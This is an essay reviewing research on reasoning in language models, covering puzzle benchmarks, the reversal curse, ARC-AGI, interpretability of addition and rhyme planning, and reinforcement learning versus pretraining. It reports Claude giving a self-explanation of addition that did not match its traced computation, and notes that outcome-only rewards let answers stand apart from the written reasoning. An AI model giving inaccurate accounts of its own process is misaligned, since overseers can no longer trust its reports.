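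Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models copied reasoning steps from their training data. Their table supports this better for the small models than for o1-preview, which did about as well with two extra conditions as with none. The errors on questions with irrelevant remarks could also have another explanation. School problems seldom include an unnecessary number, so a solver might reasonably assume that the small kiwis don't count. Pupils may also use this heuristic about how people write mathematics questions, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any pupils.

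### Facts that work in only one direction

If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models did not make this very simple inference.

They invented 30 facts like this one about people who don't exist, wrote 30 versions of each, and trained GPT-3 further on them. When the training sentences gave the description first and the name second, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the question used the same order. When the training sentences gave the name first, the model almost never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts stated in both orders didn't help.

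GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals, although Meta's Llama models, which had only been pretrained, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

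The training procedure explains the failure. When a sentence begins with "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict the film from the name. It never has to predict the name from the film, so gradient descent doesn't teach it to. Detkov and Thomson's models had a similar difficulty with family relationships.

Results from other training methods support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversed task for GLM, a model that learns to fill in missing stretches of text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their usual order. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. They note that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens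 of ordinary training text, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order.

The reversal curse is evidence about how models store facts more than about whether they can reason. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt instead of the training data, models reversed it easily. The same model can therefore make an inference from a fact in its prompt but fail to make it from a fact in its training data.

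### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may not place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length while the method stays the same. The puzzle can therefore test whether a model has learned the method or only short solutions.

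*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

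Two other results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it was usually well below its limit of 64,000 tokens. And when the prompt included the solution method, so that the model only had to follow instructions, it still failed at about the same size.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, makes three objections to the original study. First, long solutions may not fit in the models' answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless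 their own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the study counted these cases as failures. Third, when Lawsen asked models for a computer program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all of their programs were correct.

The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or, for a boat that holds *k*, there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. A boat for four also makes the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, however many pairs there are. In the revised study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still couldn't solve the puzzle for three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes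 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions may be scarcer on the web than Tower of Hanoi solutions.

The objection about length is only partly right. Eight disks need 255 moves, which fit easily in a model's output, and models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. But longer solutions do give a model more chances to make a mistake. The table shows how often a solver would complete the puzzle if it got each move right 99.5% or 99.9% of the time.

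| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99.5% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |

A solver who understands the method but occasionally makes mistakes would therefore seem to collapse at some problem size. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still make mistakes.

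A constant rate of mistakes can't explain all of these results, though. If a model made a mistake about once every 40 moves, it would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Its chance of a mistake on each move depended on the size of the puzzle, which shouldn't happen if it was following one method throughout.

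The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write the program from memory. Lawsen also acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not whether they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues had already given them the method in one experiment.

Later work has concentrated on how well models carry out a plan they are given. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, then had them carry out a long series of simple steps. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though smaller ones did single steps just as well. *LEAD* (2026) also supplies the strategy, for the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers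 puzzle, and separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in working out the resulting position.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system split the puzzle into individual moves and had language models vote on each one. A model working alone and making one mistake per thousand moves would have had practically no chance of doing this. The system's designers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the language models didn't solve the puzzle by themselves. But the result shows that the limit reported in 2025 came largely from errors building up over a long answer, and that other software can correct those errors.

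By the definition of reasoning used here, steps must still work when the particulars change, such as when the Tower of Hanoi has more disks. The models of early 2025 met this standard for short puzzles but not for long ones. People solving the puzzle in their heads would presumably fail at far fewer than eight disks, but they can use pencil and paper. The models could also write down the position after every move, but often didn't.

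### Games without instructions

Altered problems keep the logic of the original, so a model may have practised that logic many times. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tries to avoid this in its ARC-AGI tests by using a different rule in every problem. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. At least two people had solved each problem, while the best language models at the time scored a few per cent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 per cent.

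ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and how to win. People can solve every game, but the best model when the test was released scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context.

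The foundation ran both tests itself, on games it keeps private, so the scores are more than a developer's claims about its own product. The Standard score is the one to compare with other models' scores, because all the models use the same software. GPT-6 Astra was the same model in both tests, so the gap between its two scores means that its failures with the Standard harness came partly from how it kept track of a long game, rather than from an inability to work out the rules. The million-move Tower of Hanoi result likewise depended on software that kept each step short.

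These scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only recall, because nobody had written about the hidden games and one fixed rule would not solve them all. The scores are weaker evidence that models can solve entirely new kinds of problem. Earlier ARC games are public, so a developer can train a model on games in the same style, and the model may learn general habits for exploring them. Using those habits on the hidden games would still be generalisation, but to new games of a familiar type. The scores also don't show that predicting text produced the skill, since reinforcement learning may have contributed much of it.

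### Open problems in mathematics

A problem that no mathematician has solved is the furthest a test can get from recall. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical questions, many of which are still open. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has assembled a set of 68 open ones. In September 2026, it reported that AI had solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Solving even one problem that specialists have tried and failed to solve would be a mathematical result, but two solutions out of 68 is hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning ability. Some of Erdős's questions have attracted decades of work and others very little attention, so the two that were solved may have been neglected ones. A larger budget might also have produced more solutions.

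A problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, explained that GPT-5 had found published papers he hadn't known about. Finding such papers is useful, but it is a search for existing answers. Counting a solved problem as evidence of reasoning therefore requires both checking the proof and searching the literature.

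### How language models add

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model that adds correctly uses the method taught at school. Researchers have looked inside models to find out, mostly with sums of numbers of up to a few digits.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that several open models, including Llama 3 8B, add with a large collection of simple rules. Each rule belongs to a unit that responds to a pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more probable. One unit raised the probability of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers labelled it a detector of results from 4 to 6. Other units respond to a range of results or to a particular last digit. No single rule gives the answer, but more rules usually support the right answer than any other answer. The researchers found that these rules together explained most of the models' accuracy and appeared early in training.

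*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes the way models represent the numbers themselves. The researchers found that a number *a* is stored roughly as a combination of these quantities:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows with the number, and each pair of cosine and sine goes around a circle once every *T* steps, so together they trace a helix, like the thread of a screw. With *T* = 10, the numbers 17, 27 and 37 are at the same point on the circle, which makes the last digit easy to read. The small networks that learned to add modulo 113 also turned numbers into angles.

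To check that the helix wasn't just a flexible curve that would fit anything, the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and used it to replace the model's activity for the other 20%. The replacement still worked, but it failed when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the parts of the activity that contain the helix damaged addition about as much as removing the whole layer. The model therefore uses the helix to add, though the helix didn't capture everything about numbers that the model needed for other tasks.

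*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced a similar calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and followed how its internal features, such as a pattern for "Texas" or for numbers ending in 6, affected one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum and another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which matched what people write about addition but not the calculation the researchers had traced.

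Neither estimating a sum's size nor finding its last digit is enough to add two numbers, but together these heuristics can give the exact answer. For example, numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, only one of them is close enough. A combination of heuristics can therefore be a correct algorithm over a limited range. For longer numbers, the model would also need rules for the middle digits and an estimate precise enough to determine each carry. A model that uses this method may not have learned those rules, whereas the school method works for numbers of any length.

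Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 outside arithmetic exercises. In one case, a citation, the model had to predict the year a journal volume was published, which it did by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first issue. This is a good example of premise 1 of the argument from hard cases, since ordinary text contained a hidden sum and the model reduced its error by adding. It doesn't support premise 4, because the model's method was not a general procedure for addition.

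### Two-step recall and rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model continued with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce this answer. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model used the state as an intermediate step and did not rely only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text.

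This comes close to meeting the definition of reasoning. The intermediate step was there and affected the answer, and the next step still worked when the researchers changed the particulars. But they also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step path. The model was reasoning and using an association at the same time, and a correct answer alone couldn't have shown how much each contributed.

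Their other well-known example concerns planning. Claude was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" and no longer rhymed.

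When writing a rhyming line, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the last word first and chose the earlier words to fit it. A model that only looked for a suitable next word would have had to find the rhyme at the end of the line. The result counts against the common claim that a next-token predictor can't plan ahead. It also agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that, in small models, training on later tokens changes what a model computes at earlier positions. But Claude had also been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage of training taught it to plan its rhymes.

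Both examples come from single prompts, which the researchers chose because their method worked well on them. They say it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced an approximation of the model, which may have left out other processes, although changing the features in the real model had the effects they predicted. Nobody has traced how a model writes a long proof or plays a game of ARC-AGI-3 in this way. The clearest evidence about mechanisms is therefore limited to short and fairly easy tasks, and the mechanisms behind the most impressive results are still unknown.

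## How much of current models' reasoning comes from prediction

The strongest systems of 2026 have succeeded at new games and open mathematical problems, but they may have learned much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning rather than by predicting text. Their success therefore doesn't by itself confirm that predicting the hardest parts of text forces models to reason and to model the world.

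### Learning from checked answers

To improve reasoning, developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists several kinds of checker, including programs that compare answers with known results, run tests on code or verify proofs.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula for the most common version. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then gives each solution a weight:

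weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. All the tokens in a solution have the same weight, so an irrelevant remark gets as much credit as a decisive step. If all eight solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

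In pretraining, the text supplies the right token even if the model thought it very unlikely. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a right answer itself before the program can reinforce it. There are two main hypotheses about what this training does:

- It brings out reasoning that pretraining had already produced, by making it more frequent.
- It creates reasoning that pretraining had not produced.

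If later training only brings out existing reasoning, the success of current models is indirect evidence that prediction produces reasoning. That evidence is much weaker if later training creates new reasoning.

Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning can overlap. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes STaR, a method that discards a model's wrong solutions and trains the model to predict the next token of the right ones. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the model generates the text and a checker selects it.

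### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared base models, which had not yet had any post-training, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem:

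pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 2% with one attempt, overtakes the trained model at 46 attempts, and reaches 99% at 256. The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

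Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, shows a milder version of this pattern. The competition problems in this table were not in the training set.

| Model | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
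| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their claim that base models consistently overtake models trained with reinforcement learning as the number of attempts grows. At 256 attempts on the competition problems, three of the six reinforcement learning methods they compared still finished ahead of the base model, by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions on the only two problems the researchers checked, which suggests that it could have written them.

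More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would give the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems on a test of school mathematics, and at least one solution was properly reasoned for 24 of them. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, not counting one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's success on school mathematics, but six AIME problems are too few to conclude much about harder problems.

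The pattern was similar in programming, which is a better check against guessing because code seldom passes a whole set of tests by luck. But the models in that comparison had some post-training before this reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone had taught them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small mathematical model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model was right on about 24% of single attempts and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from formatting, and longer training modestly improved reasoning.

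These results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. But making those abilities more reliable can matter a great deal in long solutions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where mistakes add up. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. Training can therefore make the whole problem solvable in a practical number of attempts, even if the base model could already do every step.

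Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on long solutions from a more capable one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. It learned by predicting the text of those solutions, so prediction can teach a model to solve new problems when the text spells out the reasoning. However, the more capable model had been trained with reinforcement learning, and people seldom write out their thinking at such length.

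### Habits that must come first

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that the same reinforcement learning improved one model much more than another of the same size. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

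The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits first, it matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Examples of the habits that reached wrong answers worked just as well, while Llama scored 30% to 35% when trained on chains of meaningless filler, so the improvement came from the habits rather than from correct answers or extra length.

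Gandhi and colleagues then tried to produce the habits through pretraining. Checking and backtracking were rare in the 200,000 mathematical web documents they examined. They trained Llama to predict 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that another model had rewritten to show the habits. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the habits improved little.

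This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a model the habits that reinforcement learning builds on. But it also counts against the idea that predicting ordinary text is enough. Llama had learned little about checking its work or starting again from its original pretraining, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked. Authors usually publish the solution that worked and leave out their failed attempts, so a model can learn to predict the finished text without learning how they found the answer.

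Nobody outside Qwen's developer knows exactly why it had these habits. One explanation is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model still predicts the next token, but in text that developers have selected, such as worked solutions. The abilities of a modern "base" model may therefore come from predicting this selected text rather than ordinary writing.

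### When reinforcement learning adds something new

To separate the effects of each training stage, researchers need to know all the data a model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems, such as working out how many animals live in a zoo. They could set the number of arithmetic operations in each problem, and counted a solution as right only if every step was right, so a lucky guess was very unlikely to count.

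In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Consistent with Yue and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempts at new problems of this length but not its pass@128, the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The trained model also solved more problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

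This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming tests well, so reinforcement learning adds little there beyond reliability. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which it added more on less familiar tasks. In one, ProRL, longer training improved models on artificial reasoning tasks where their base models were weak. In another, by Yuan and colleagues, trained models could combine functions in ways that the base model could not.

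But reinforcement learning still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data, and included only its simplest problems. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, the model still couldn't solve problems in that setting after reinforcement learning. When they made up 1%, it could learn to solve problems with as many as 20 operations.

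In these experiments, pretraining taught the individual operations, and reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them in longer solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model had almost perfect pass@128 on familiar lengths but almost never solved problems twice as long, so prediction had not taught it a procedure that worked regardless of length. A language model trained on trillions of varied tokens might do better than a tiny one trained on a single kind of problem.

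Higher scores after reinforcement learning don't always mean better reasoning, because a model can reach a right answer through invalid steps. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, scores on the longest problems rose another 4 to 5 percentage points, with one attempt per problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests the written steps more directly by cutting a chain of thought short at different points and measuring how much the answer changes. It concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

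### Thinking before predicting the next token

Researchers have also tried to use prediction to train reasoning directly. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model write a chain of thought before it predicted a token. In their example, the text begins "Electric force grows with charge", and the model considers what a physics explanation would mention next before it answers "size". It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Any text can therefore provide training problems without anyone writing questions and answers.

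The researchers used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and trained only on tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter model predicted the right token in problems kept out of training. The columns set increasingly strict thresholds for how uncertain the original model was.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
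| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, thinking first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pretraining, thinking first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The original model had already learned to reason about mathematics from another model's solutions, but it predicted text far worse when it thought first than when it predicted directly, possibly because it was unused to the task. Being able to reason didn't automatically make it better at predicting text. After training, thinking first helped, but only by about 3 to 4 percentage points compared with the original model's direct predictions, and some of that gain may have come from practice on this kind of text. The trained model still got three quarters of the hardest tokens wrong, and nobody knows how many of those errors were avoidable.

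Ordinary prediction training on the same text reduced the original model's score on a separate set of reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%, while reinforcement pretraining raised it to 56.3%. The test had only 200 problems, so the rise could partly be chance, but the fall is far too large to be chance. The training text consisted of finished competition solutions, so learning to predict them may have taught the model to stop thinking at length.

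*RLP* (2025) describes a similar method with a reward that measures prediction error directly:

reward = log (probability of the actual token after thinking) − log (probability without thinking)

In Sutskever's detective novel example, a model might give the culprit's name on the last page a probability of 1/8 without a chain of thought and 1/2 after one that goes over the clues. With base-2 logarithms, that chain of thought would earn a reward of 2 bits. A chain of thought that lowered the probability of the right name would earn a negative reward.

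These methods support the argument's claim that reasoning can reduce prediction error. They also show that ordinary pretraining gives the model no chance to write down a private thought and learn whether it helped. Dong and colleagues started with a model that could already reason, so their results are not evidence that prediction creates reasoning from nothing.

### What Sutskever said in 2025

By November 2025, Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduced a second bug when he asked it to fix one, then brought back the first when he asked it to fix the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the models' high test scores.

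Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so. He suspected that developers unintentionally make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

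Sutskever also applied the criticism to pretraining. He still described text as the world projected by people, much as he had in 2023, but now said it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He suggested that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain how people learn them, so he thought people must simply be better at learning than models.

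His newer remarks are technically consistent with his 2023 claim that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it, since he could think that real models don't predict well enough. But they make that claim less useful for explaining current models. With enough examples, a model can predict a lot of text correctly while generalising much less than a person would, as Patel suggested when he compared pretraining to 10,000 hours of free practice.

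Sutskever offered no measurements, and his company depends on the idea that the field needs new methods. He also spoke before models achieved high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Those scores show that a model can succeed at unfamiliar games, but not that it learns from as little experience as a person does.

### Whether reinforcement learning is a small addition

Defenders of prediction can reply that reinforcement learning adds only a little to what pretraining has built. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this point in 2016 when he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on top of a cake. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, says that reinforcement learning had usually changed a language model's parameters only slightly, but would probably change them more in the future. It also says that GPT-4 scored 90% on a microeconomics exam before training on human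 preferences and 77% afterwards, which means the preference training can't have been the source of its ability in economics. But preference training mainly teaches a model how to behave, and the exam results don't carry over to later training on checked answers.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls next-token prediction the most powerful learning algorithm that AI companies use. He suggests that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he admits this is an oversimplification. Children also do exercises and find out which answers were wrong, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Some of the commenters he answers also consider reinforcement learning a small addition, but conclude that models are still only predictors and don't really think.

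Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does, but its share of the computing power may no longer be small. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, even for a solution of 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore can't teach a model nearly as many facts from the same amount of text. Sutskever told Patel that companies now seemed to use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was only repeating what people had posted on Twitter.

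Reinforcement learning on text could hardly begin without pretraining. A model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 6 × 10⁴⁴ attempts, and it would learn nothing until it did. Pretraining makes right answers common enough to reinforce. Current models therefore need prediction, but much of their reasoning may still come from later training.
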